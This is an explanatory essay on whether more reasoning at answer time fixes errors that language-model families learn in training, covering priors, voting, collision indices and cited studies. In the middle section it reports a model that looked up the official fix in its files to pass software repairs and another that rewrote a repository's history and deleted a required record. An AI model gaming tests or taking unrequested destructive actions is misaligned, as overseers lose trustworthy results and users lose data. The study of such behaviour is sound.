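# Can more reasoning at answer time remove errors that a model family learned in training?

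## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers release these models in successive versions, and many recent versions can reason through a question in writing before answering. Versions from one developer sometimes return the same wrong answer to the same question. Researchers disagree about whether more of this written reasoning would remove such an error, or whether what the models learned in training would bring it back.

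In a hypothetical case, a developer has released three models, A, B and C, in three years. A user gives each model a word problem whose correct answer is 57, and all three answer 42. The user then raises the setting that controls how long each model reasons before answering and asks again. All three answer 42 again.

The user can conclude that the error is not limited to one release, and that the amount of extra reasoning tried did not fix it in these attempts. With only one attempt per model and setting, the user can't tell whether model C returns 42 nearly always or only six times in ten. Ten times as much reasoning might still produce 57. The six answers also don't show that the models learned 42 in training, since a person who skipped a sentence of the problem might get the same answer. The reasoning setting may not even have taken effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency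 Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes how another researcher tried to switch a hosted model's reasoning on and off, and found that the provider accepted the instruction but ignored it.

A real case close to the invented one appeared in May 2026. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks asked consumer chat products whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 feet away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With reasoning off, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking, in the same words. With reasoning on, all but GPT-5.4 answered correctly. The tests were informal and mostly single runs. The identical wording may also mean that the four product names share a response path, as chorrocks suspects. If so, the four identical answers amount to one observation.

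A *model family* is one developer's line of models, and a *generation* is one release in it. Generations may or may not share a base model or training data, and outsiders often cannot tell. A *systematic error* is a wrong answer that a model gives on most repeated attempts at the same question, rather than a guess that varies between attempts. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of models on mortgage applications, similarly distinguishes random guessing from "consistent false belief". It poses each question with two different sets of documents and compares the errors. A Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong after getting the first wrong as after getting it right; for GPT-5.5 the ratio was 6.8. This suggests that the errors are stable but does not prove it, because a model that guesses on hard questions will also tend to fail both versions of them.

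### What training makes likely

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, a developer shows the model passages of text, mostly from the internet, and has it predict each next word. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next word slightly more probable. In post-training, the developer adjusts the same weights using examples of good answers and rewards for responses that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct.

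Both stages leave some answers more probable than others. The *training prior* is what a model's weights make likely before it has worked through the particulars of a question. McCoy, Yao and colleagues, in *Embers of autoregression*, explain its pull with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output),

where the left-hand factor measures how well the output fits the input and P(output) how common the output is in general. When a model decodes a simple cipher, only one sentence fits, so P(output) ought not to matter. But a model's estimate of fit is never exact. Several candidates stay in play, and the commoner sentence gains from that. GPT-4 decoded a message whose last part read "their names were chanted for security reasons" and wrote "changed" for "chanted". On one such cipher it decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer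 was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. GPT-4 is an old model now, and McCoy and colleagues mostly asked it for a bare answer, so the percentages are history. The mechanism applies to any model that estimates fit imperfectly.

With newer models, researchers can measure the prior quite directly. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven models with public weights answer a car-wash question with "walk" or "drive", without writing any reasoning first. At 100 metres, six of the models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question. When the researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, the need to bring the car moved every model towards driving by a roughly constant amount, but distance still influenced the choice. The six failing models switched to "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, so the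 habit acted as a bias that a stronger consideration could outweigh.

Such habits may come more from pretraining than from later instruction training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 cognitive biases, such as a preference for a treatment with "90% survival" over one with "10% mortality". They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each on the instruction examples meant for the other. Models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction examples. If that holds for large commercial models, B and C could inherit A's error by sharing A's base. Whether it holds is quite uncertain, because the models studied are small and old, and the study did not cover the heavy reinforcement learning (training by reward) behind current reasoning models.

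### From question to answer

A reasoning model first writes a *reasoning trace*, the text it produces for itself before its final answer, also called a chain of thought. Each word of the trace becomes part of the input for the next word, and the whole trace becomes part of the input for the answer. The probability of an answer is therefore a sum over all the traces the model might write:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace).

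Suppose that in the invented case the models tend to overlook one sentence of the problem, and 30% of model C's traces take it into account. The model answers 57 with probability 0.95 after such a trace and 0.05 after any other. It then answers 57 on 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 32% of attempts, and 42 may well remain the usual answer. If longer reasoning raised the share of traces that use the sentence to 80%, the model would answer 57 on 77% of attempts. If it only lengthened the traces that overlook the sentence, the rate would stay at 32%. The training prior affects both factors, since the weights determine which traces are likely and which answer follows from them.

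### Three forms of effort

*Reasoning effort* is the computation a model spends answering a question. Researchers call increasing it test-time or inference-time scaling, which the survey *Trust but Verify!* (2025) defines as spending more computation on the output without changing the weights. Effort comes in three forms, and a finding about one may not apply to the others.

Some models have a setting that makes them write a longer reasoning trace, and researchers can also control the length directly. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method for shortening or extending the trace. To shorten it, researchers insert the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model gives its current best answer. To extend it, they suppress that marker and append the word "Wait", and the model continues from what it has written.

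A model can also answer the same question several times from scratch, and each attempt is called a sample. *Majority voting*, or self-consistency, returns the most common answer among the samples. *Coverage*, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Coverage can be much higher than the accuracy of majority voting. If model C gives the correct answer, 57, on 32% of attempts, the chance that at least one of four attempts is right is 1 − 0.68⁴, about 79%, but a vote will usually return 42 if most of the other attempts agree on it. High coverage helps only someone who can recognise the right answer among the samples.

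Finally, a model can check and revise, criticising its own answer and writing a new one. Whether this improves accuracy depends on how accurate the initial answers are. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the change in accuracy as (1 − p)r − pd, where p is the accuracy of the initial answers, r is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and d is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. With r at 20% and d at 10%, a model that starts at 60% accuracy gains two percentage points, and a model that starts at 70% loses one.

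Yang and colleagues also compared these forms on fixed models. On 60 competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 77% when it answered once, 80% after a round of criticism and revision, and 87% when it chose among three answers of its own. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 52%, 50% and 50% in the same setups. Each setup was run only once per problem, and a two-point difference is a single problem, too small to interpret. But choosing among three answers raised DeepSeek's score by ten points and did not raise Qwen's, which hints that the benefit of the same method depends on the model. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a sharper contrast for models that check mathematical proofs step by step. Longer reasoning raised the score of gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from about 60 to 71 out of 100. Drawing many samples at low effort and keeping the best one brought no meaningful gain.

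### Outside evidence

These forms of effort use only what is already in the model's weights or in the question. Tools and documents add *outside evidence*, such as a calculator's output, a search result, a failed program run, or a verdict from a separate checker. Such evidence can correct a model that would never have corrected itself. If model C answers 57 after running a short program, the program may have corrected the error, and the user has learned little about reasoning. Unless the text states otherwise, "effort" means effort without tools.

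Tasks are harder to compare when they give a model different amounts of outside feedback as it works. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the mathematics problems gave no feedback, the programming problems let a model run its program on public examples, and the office and command-line tasks returned a response to every action. More effort on a programming task can therefore mean more thinking, more testing, or both.

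*TuringSpace* (2026), a study of models that solve visual puzzles on a screen, shows why the distinction matters. It traces each failure to one decisive wrong belief formed in the first steps, such as a misreading of the screen. The model later questioned that belief in 89.4% of the failed attempts, but had given it up by the end in only 7.5%. In 6.5% it switched to the correct belief, almost always after the screen had shown that the puzzle could no longer be solved. Because the analysis covers only failures, it leaves out misreadings that models corrected in time, so these figures don't measure how often reasoning succeeds.

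### Two explanations and their predictions

One explanation of the repeated 42 is a shared training prior, meaning that the three models learned a tendency to answer 42 from a common base model or overlapping data. If so, 42 should keep or increase its share of attempts as effort rises. The other explanation is insufficient reasoning, meaning that each model could work out 57 but stopped too soon. In that case, 57 should replace 42 in a growing share of attempts as effort rises. Because both predictions concern shares, testing them requires repeated attempts at each effort setting.

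There are two other possible explanations. The question may naturally lead to one mistake, which people and unrelated models also make. Or the answer key may be wrong, and 42 may be the correct answer.

The two main explanations do not exclude each other, because one concerns where an error comes from and the other what would remove it. A habit learned in training may decide the answer at low effort but give way when the model reasons more. The car-wash results from chorrocks would fit that description if the products really ran four different models, since the short distance suggests walking and a few lines of reasoning lead the model to consider the car. Conversely, a model that lacks a fact may fail at every level of effort without any habit pushing it towards a particular answer.

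*Error correlation* is how much more often two models fail on the same questions than their accuracies alone predict. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a stricter version. It counts the cases in which two models choose the same wrong answer, then subtracts the number expected from the two error rates and from how strongly other models favor one wrong answer to the question. The *collision index* is the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from a single model's attempts at one question are the same.

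A *same-weights comparison* runs one model with reasoning on and off, or at several effort levels, so what the model learned in training stays the same. Althoubi did this with two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba that can run with or without reasoning. Comparing a reasoning model with a different, non-reasoning model cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually also differ in training data and size.

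A *conflict item* and a *control item* are two nearly identical questions, and the habitual answer is wrong on the conflict item but right on the control item. Li and colleagues pair the trip to wash a car with a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, for which walking is sensible. Without the control, an answer of "drive" could mean either that the model noticed the car must be there or that it favours driving for any errand. In 100 such pairs on everyday decisions, Claude Opus 4.6 made essentially no errors on the conflict items but still chose the needlessly cautious option on 18% of attempts at the controls.

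### Three views, and what hangs on them

One view is that enough reasoning removes the error, because the model already has what it needs and can use it if it reasons for longer. An opposing view is that a reasoning model tends to settle on the answer that training made likely, so more reasoning produces the same mistake after more text. A third view is that further steps help when steps are missing, but do little when the model lacks a fact or has misread the question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) touches on this distinction when it describes work on test-time computation as often a search for a correct reasoning path rather than a matter of the model's inherent knowledge.

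Which of these views is right affects how developers and customers should spend their money. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), scaling computation at answer time has become widespread among developers, and their customers pay for it by the word. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, letting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash choose among three answers raised the cost of a mathematics problem from about 5 cents to about 18. That is a low price if it changes the result from 42 to 57. If a habit learned in training persists despite the extra computation, the developer has to change the training. Customers can't do that, so they do better to spend the money on outside evidence, such as a document, a program or an independent check.

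## The view that enough reasoning removes the error

The case for more reasoning starts from a limit on models that answer at once. If a question takes more steps than a model can carry out before it writes its first word, the model has to answer from unfinished work, and the training prior then strongly influences the answer. In the invented case, room for the missing steps would change the answer from 42 to 57 without changing the weights.

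### What a written trace adds

Almost all large language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the words at once but needs the output of the layer below, so the number of steps the stack can perform in sequence is the same for a question of ten words or ten thousand. The model can perform more steps in sequence by writing, because each word it writes is fed back through the whole stack, and the new run can build on the result of the previous one.

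A shell game shows the difference between working in written steps and answering at once. Someone hides a ball under the second of five cups, then swaps cups 2 and 5, cups 1 and 3, cups 5 and 4, and cups 4 and 1. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap gets 5, 5, 4, 1, and only has to apply one swap at a time to the last position it wrote. A model that answers at once has to combine all the swaps inside its layers. It may manage four or even forty, for instance by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs. But it has a fixed number of layers, so they can't combine all the swaps if the list is long enough.

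Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, make this precise. The shell game is a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of states (here the five positions) that moves between them as it reads its input. Earlier proofs had placed a transformer that writes nothing before its answer inside a class called TC⁰, roughly the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right, some finite-state machines lie outside that class. Merrill and Sabharwal then ask how much t(n) written steps add on an input of length n, and prove that

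TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)).

If a Turing machine (the standard abstract computer) can solve a problem in t(n) steps on an input of length n, some transformer can solve it with t(n) written steps. In the proof, each written step represents one step of the machine, and the transformer looks back through its own text to recover what the machine had stored. The gain is slight if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If it grows in proportion to the input length, transformers can simulate every finite-state machine. With a polynomial number of steps, they can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

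Other theorists reached similar results. Merrill and Sabharwal report that Feng and colleagues had just shown that a trace lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a later proof for models with finite numerical precision, which is closer to real hardware. It shows that a trace lets a model with a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise require the number of layers to grow in proportion to the number of steps.

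These theorems show what some setting of the weights could do, but not that training finds that setting. They also concern problems of ever-increasing size, and a short word problem with the answer 57 may not exceed what a large model can do in one pass. Once a trace contains all the steps a problem needs, the theory gives no reason to expect a longer one to help.

Measurements on chains of simple inferences mostly fit the theory. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning got about 4% of questions wrong when one stated fact gave the answer, 58% when it had to link two facts, and 85% when it had to link three. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a low error rate that still rose with the length of the chain. Since these are two different models, their training may account for part of the gap. In a short student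 abstract, *When Reasoning Collapses*, Ikramullah, Majeed and Lee (2026) report the opposite pattern. Asking five models to explain their reasoning helped a little on short chains but often hurt on longer ones. However, they varied the prompt, and a model like GPT-5 may still reason without showing it when asked for a direct answer.

### How training on checkable problems teaches checking

Extra reasoning steps help only if the model uses them well. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many reasoning traces for each problem, the program marks the final answers, and training makes traces with correct answers more likely and those with wrong answers less likely. The model can learn to check its work this way without being shown how. For example, it may put its answer back into the problem, find a contradiction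 and try another approach. If traces that include these steps reach correct answers more often, the steps become more common in later traces.

A model trained this way may still lean towards 42 at the start. But it has also learned to test a candidate answer before giving it, which can overcome that initial lean if the trace is long enough to include the test.

The effort setting is also a product of training in many models. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) list several training methods in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in their instructions. The developers of Kimi K3 penalised traces that exceeded a limit on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Thinking Machines Lab penalised its model Inkling for each token during training and varied the penalty with the effort level. These methods make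 traces longer at higher settings, but Sun and colleagues point out that none guarantees a better result on every question.

### Puzzles that a model can't answer from memory

Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, tested how reasoning effort affects performance on sudoku and 19 other kinds of logic puzzle. The 300 puzzles come from a Japanese community whose members share puzzles freely but consider it bad manners to post solutions, so the answers are unlikely to be in a model's training data. A solver program confirmed that each puzzle has exactly one solution. In the main test, GPT-5.2 received the rules, an example and the puzzle as text, and had to return the complete list of moves in one reply, without tools.

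| Effort setting | Correct | Wrong | Request failed | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 299 | 0 | not listed |
| Low | 7 | 293 | 0 | $0.07 |
| Medium | 28 | 272 | 0 | $0.47 |
| High | 62 | 235 | 3 | $1.07 |
| Highest | 81 | 87 | 132 | $3.76 |

Waugh describes this as an 81-fold improvement, but a second lucky solution without reasoning would have halved that ratio. The rise from 0.3% to 27% is much more reliable, even though Waugh ran each setting only once, and it is far larger than the three-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 at medium effort. Claude Opus 4.6 improved similarly, from 1 correct puzzle to 82, when Waugh turned on its extended thinking.

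At the highest setting, many requests never returned an answer. Waugh's text gives the failure rate as 35%, but the full results list 132 failures in 300 requests, or 44%. All of the failures occurred after one to four hours, most after two to three, which suggests a time limit on the provider's servers. Of the 168 answers returned, 48% were correct, compared with 21% at the high setting. The unanswered puzzles were probably harder, so 48% likely overstates how accurate the model would have been if every request had finished.

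These results are good evidence that a model can fail because it takes too few reasoning steps, but weaker evidence about cases where a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. A model that fills in a sudoku without working it out can go wrong in thousands of ways, and Waugh reports only whether each solution was right, not whether the wrong ones matched. Reasoning alone was also not enough, since the thinking version of Qwen3-235B solved only one of the 300 puzzles.

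### Errors as short programs

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, examined wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. A common wrong answer from people is to turn the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

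LeGris and colleagues searched for a short program that would produce each wrong grid. They gave a language model the correct program and the wrong grid, and had it propose changes to at most eight lines. They then ran each altered program and kept it only if it reproduced the wrong grid, allowing up to two mismatched cells on all but the smallest grids. The open model GPT-OSS-120B attempted 400 puzzles ten times at each of three effort levels, so its results can be compared across effort levels with the same weights.

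| Effort | Accuracy | Wrong grids analysed | Matched by a program | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.0% | 2,491 | 1,565 | 62.8% |
| Medium | 51.0% | 1,738 | 1,031 | 59.3% |
| High | 72.3% | 652 | 355 | 54.4% |

From low to high effort, errors that a program matched fell by 77%, and unmatched errors fell by 68%. So effort removed rule-like mistakes at least as readily as the others. However, LeGris and colleagues left out responses with no readable grid, which made up 411 of the 1,153 wrong responses at high effort but only 38 of the 2,040 at medium. Even if a program had matched all 411, the high-effort count would be 766, still well below the 1,031 at medium effort.

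A short program describes a rule that yields the wrong grid, but it doesn't show why the model adopted that rule or whether the rule is a learned habit. A solver with no prior preference for rightmost shapes will still produce the rightmost-shape answer if it tries that rule on two examples and stops there. The same method also matched about half of the errors people made.

LeGris and colleagues think that both people and models settle for a rule that fits enough of the evidence because their search is limited. As evidence, they compared error programs with programs fitted to correct answers on the same set of puzzles. The error programs were 29% shorter at low effort and 19% shorter at high effort, so cruder rules gave way to more elaborate ones as the model reasoned more. However, a trained preference for simple rules that weakens with effort would produce much the same result. The model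 also made fewer errors at high effort, and a larger share of them were of the most common kind, in which the program relies on the wrong feature of the grid. That kind grew from 43% of matched errors at low effort to 62% at high effort.

### Unfinished traces

Some answers are wrong only because the model ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* (Rathva, 2026), a small workshop study, tested three open reasoning models on 15 competition problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt. Of the 11 errors that Rathva classified, eight occurred because the limit cut off the trace. On one problem, two models were a single step from the answer when they ran out of tokens, and the grading procedure treated an intermediate result as their final answer. The natural remedy for such errors is a higher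 limit.

On another problem, all three models finished within the token limit but made the same invalid simplification and answered 196 instead of 756. On a problem whose answer was 797, the model QwQ-32B was cut off at 4,096 tokens. With the limit doubled to 8,192, it finished and showed that its candidate answer of 34 was wrong, but submitted 34 anyway.

Rathva's counts conflict, so these cases are only illustrations. The slides list 12 attempts that finished naturally, 11 of them correct. That leaves one finished wrong answer, but the 196 problem alone has three. The accuracy figures imply that 34 of the 45 attempts were wrong, but only 11 of those are classified.

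A different kind of test gives some evidence that unfinished answers matter beyond this study. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean-language benchmark with images, compares the thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-VL-32B. The researchers inspected 25 questions that the non-thinking version answered correctly and the thinking version did not. In 18 of them, the thinking version's reasoning was not obviously worse, but it stopped before reaching a complete final answer. In some other cases, it settled on a familiar interpretation too early and built a coherent but wrong solution on it.

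### Whether a higher average removes a particular error

The main criticism of this view is that its evidence consists of averages. A model's score can rise from 25% to 72% through gains on other questions while it still gives the wrong answer 42 to one question as often as before. The average can also rise when the model gets worse on some questions.

Sun and colleagues looked for such losses by running eight models at several effort levels on the same tasks with the same prompts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options, raising Inkling from low to medium effort gained 21 questions and lost five, for a net gain of 16. A question counted as lost if Inkling answered it correctly at least once in four attempts at low effort but failed all four at medium. Losses were more common on tasks in which a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. On 89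 command-line tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gained five and lost eight between its two highest effort settings.

Individual failures show how extra work can go wrong. The model GLM-5.2 passed a task to clean up a code repository at its lower effort setting. At maximum effort, it did more checking, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record that the task's test required.

A score that rises with effort may not reflect better reasoning. On 44 software repairs, GPT-5.6-sol solved 61% at low effort and 77% at the highest setting. Sun and colleagues then noticed that the project history in the model's files contained the official fix, and that the model had looked it up on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest. When they removed the history and restricted network access, the model solved 59% at both settings. Tests that give a model tools can therefore overstate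 how much extra reasoning helps.

Defenders of the view can reply that many of the losses are due to chance. A task that a model solves half the time at both settings will appear as a loss in a quarter of single-run comparisons. Making four attempts per question doesn't remove the problem. A model that guessed among four options at both settings would get at least one of four attempts right on 68% of questions and miss all four on 32%, so 22% of questions would look like losses. Sun and colleagues say that such reversals occur "at rates comparable to chance" in a set of programming tasks with four runs per setting, and they do not claim that effort lowers the chance of success on any task.

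Their data on those programming tasks also support the defenders. All five models in the comparison did better with two high-effort attempts than with a low-effort attempt followed by a high-effort retry. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded on 80% of tasks with two high-effort attempts and on 77% with one attempt at each level. If models could reliably solve many tasks at low effort that they reliably failed at high effort, the mixed attempts should have done better. Some tasks may still suit low effort, but probably not many.

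Scores close to 100% are the best reply to the complaint about averages. GPT-5.6-sol attempted 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, ten times each, answering in a single reply without tools. It got 55.3% of attempts right with reasoning off and 99.7% at high effort, where only one attempt in 300 was wrong. A systematic error recurs on most attempts at a question, so none remained on these 30 problems at high effort. Sun and colleagues don't report how many of the roughly 134 wrong attempts without reasoning repeated the same answer, so we don't know how many systematic errors the reasoning removed. But Althoubi's comparison on Qwen3 found that reasoning reduced the number of problems the model mostly fails.

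This argument is weaker outside competition mathematics, which is close to the checkable problems that developers train these models on. On GPQA, GPT-5.6-sol reached 93.1% at its highest setting, which leaves about 55 wrong attempts. These could be slips scattered across many questions, or the model could have got as many as 13 questions wrong all four times. Some may also be refusals, which Sun and colleagues counted as wrong.

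The view also needs a limit on what counts as enough. Otherwise, any remaining error can be blamed on too little reasoning, and no experiment can count against the view. Merrill and Sabharwal concede that the polynomial number of steps in their strongest result is probably out of reach for a large model in practice, and GPT-5.2's requests in Waugh's test were already failing after hours of computation. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), which had Claude Opus 4.6 translate logic into a formal language, failed attempts used four to six times as much reasoning as successful ones. Hard items tend to produce long traces, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning does harm, but it suggests that many of the failures did not come from short reasoning. The paper predicts little benefit from longer reasoning alone. A testable version of the view would set a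 reasoning budget in advance, for example by predicting that model C will answer 57 on most attempts once it reasons ten times as long as it does now.

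## The view that reasoning settles on the answer training made likely

On the opposing view, model C would still answer 42 after ten times as much reasoning, only with a longer justification. The argument starts from the fact that the same weights that make 42 likely as a quick answer also produce every line of the reasoning trace, including the lines that check the answer.

### How an early step shapes the rest

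A model writes a trace one step at a time, so the probability of a whole trace is a product:

P(trace | question) = P(step 1 | question) × P(step 2 | question, step 1) × …

Every later factor depends on step 1. Suppose model C opens 70% of its traces by restating the problem without the sentence it tends to overlook. In those traces, its input then contains both the original problem and a shorter version that leads to 42. If the model checks its work against the shorter version, the check passes because the arithmetic is consistent.

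Whether longer reasoning helps then depends on how often the model rereads the original wording when it checks its answer. If each check has a 5% chance of including this step, ten checks correct 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of the faulty traces, and a hundred correct nearly all of them. But if in half of the faulty traces the model only ever rereads its own summary, more checks can correct at most half. The two views differ on how large the chance of correction is, which the model's weights also determine.

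Some observations fit the pessimistic version. In *TuringSpace*, models questioned the wrong belief behind a failure far more often than they gave it up. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) looks for changes of plan inside traces, and counts one only if the model signals the change in words and materially revises its approach. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o made such changes in a minority of traces, and in one set of tasks GPT-4o made them in only 1.5% to 3.1% of attempts. Traces with a change were usually less accurate than those without one. That comparison can mislead, because a model probably changes course most often on the questions it finds hardest. Both models are also old by now. Still, if changes of plan are this rare, models spend most of a long trace elaborating the approach they started with.

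The reasoning trace has usually settled the answer before the model states it. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write out its reasoning and answer four-option science questions 64 times each, then looked at the attempts that disagreed with the model's most common answer. Even in these attempts, the model typically gave its chosen letter a probability hundreds of millions of times higher than that of the next option. Among attempts at the same question, the size of this gap did not separate right answers from wrong ones. So if a habit learned in training influences the answer, it mostly does so through the trace. But different traces for the same question led the model to different answers, so a model does not always reach its most common answer.

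### Embers of next-word prediction

The best-known early version of this view is in McCoy and colleagues' *Embers of autoregression*. They argue that to predict how a system will behave, we should look at the task it was trained to do. For a language model that task was mainly next-word prediction, which would explain why GPT-4 deciphered probable sentences more reliably than improbable ones. But GPT-4 mostly answered without writing out its reasoning first, so a defender of reasoning could expect the pattern to disappear in a model trained to reason before answering.

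The same group tested that expectation on OpenAI's o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). o1 did substantially better than earlier models on many of the tests but showed the same qualitative patterns. The group had thought this might happen because o1's training probably still included next-word prediction as well as reasoning.

This result shows that a model can reason at length and still do better when the right output is probable. It comes from one two-year-old model, so it doesn't measure how strong the effect is in current models, which have had far more reinforcement learning. Newer measurements of the training prior, such as those by Li and colleagues on the car wash question, come from models that answered without a reasoning trace, so they don't show how much the prior still influences the answer when a model reasons first.

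### When a vote returns the wrong answer

Sampling more answers does not avoid the problem, because every sample comes from the same weights. Suppose a model gives the right answer on 30% of attempts and one particular wrong answer on 50%, and the other 20% of its answers are scattered. Eight attempts have a 94% chance (1 − 0.7⁸) of including the right answer at least once. But with more attempts, majority voting settles on the wrong answer, because the vote shares approach 30% and 50%.

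If the right answer stays at 30% but the errors are spread over fourteen wrong answers at 5% each, a single attempt is as accurate as before, and voting converges on the right answer. The table shows how often the vote is right in each case, with ties broken at random.

| Attempts | One wrong answer at 50% | Fourteen wrong answers at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 8 | 26% | 62% |
| 64 | 3% | over 99% |

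Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, prove that if any wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the accuracy of majority voting tends to zero as the number of samples grows. They also found that on one problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a wrong answer (2) more often than the right one (4), and accuracy fell as they added votes. On two other problems from the same contest, accuracy rose with more votes and then levelled off.

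Yu and colleagues ran only five trials per method, at a sampling temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and at 0.1 a model nearly always takes its likeliest option, which makes repeated answers more common. Other forms of effort also did better on the same problem. Voting over fifteen solutions produced a correct solution in one trial of five, repeated revision succeeded in three, and a method combining several candidates, revision and a model as judge succeeded in four. With so few trials, these differences could be luck, but the successes show that Gemini's preference for 2 could be overcome.

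### What eight votes are worth

Researchers sometimes express the limit on voting as a number of effective votes. Let ρ be the average correlation between two attempts in whether they are right. N attempts are then worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives the example of eight attempts with ρ = 0.3, which count as 8 / 3.1, or about 2.6. The formula comes from comparing how much the share of right votes varies. For independent attempts its variance is σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of a single attempt. For correlated attempts it is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, and the effective number is the one that makes the two equal. As N grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.3 even a million attempts are worth only 3.3.

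*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical preprint, derives both this limit and a limit on accuracy. Let S be everything that attempts at a question share, such as its wording and the model's blind spots, and let p(S) be the chance that one attempt is right given S. On questions with two possible answers, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half as the number of attempts grows.

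For example, suppose a model is right on 90% of attempts at four-fifths of a set of yes-or-no questions, and on 20% of attempts at the rest. Single attempts are right 76% of the time. Voting raises that towards 80% but no higher, because on the remaining fifth of the questions, more votes make a wrong majority more likely. If p(S) never fell below one half, correlation would slow voting down but not stop it from reaching the right answers.

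The correlation in this example comes from pooling easy and hard questions. Attempts at any one question are still independent draws from the same probabilities. A high ρ therefore means a model reliably fails some questions, and the reason could be a training prior, a missing fact or a misleading question.

Nitarach tried to lower the correlation by giving the voters different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. The test used gpt-oss-120b, which could run Python code, on 50 olympiad-level problems from a competition. With eight identical prompts, the model averaged 39.3 correct answers over 21 runs. Three mixtures of strategies scored 38, 40 and 40, so varying the strategies brought no clear gain.

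Nitarach concludes that the wrong answers already scatter, citing estimates of ρ that are all negative. But the formula behind the estimates gives −1/(N − 1) for any problem with both right and wrong attempts, whether or not the wrong answers agree, so the estimates aren't evidence of scatter. The competition's hosts offer a better clue, having found that at least one of twenty attempts was right on about 45.5 of the 50 problems. Some of the gap between 39.3 and 45.5 probably comes from right answers that lost the vote, and some comes from having twenty attempts instead of eight.

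### One model with reasoning on and off

None of this arithmetic shows whether reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. The collision index measures that. If a model gives n wrong answers to a question, and n_a of them are the particular answer a, then

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose that six of model C's eight attempts are wrong, and that four of the six say 42 while the other two say 40 and 51. Then C = (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.40. The index is 0 when all the wrong answers differ and 1 when they all match.

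In September 2026 Althoubi used the index to compare Qwen3's answers with reasoning on and off, keeping the weights the same. The test covered two models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode, with the same prompts, sampling settings and grading. The problems came from three mathematics sets with open answers (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice sets, GPQA-Diamond with four options and MMLU-Pro with ten. Althoubi measured how often wrong answers matched and how many problems each model mostly failed, meaning that fewer than half of its usable attempts were right.

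| Problems and model size | Collision index, off | Collision index, on | Mostly failed, off | Mostly failed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME, 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AIME, 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC, 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
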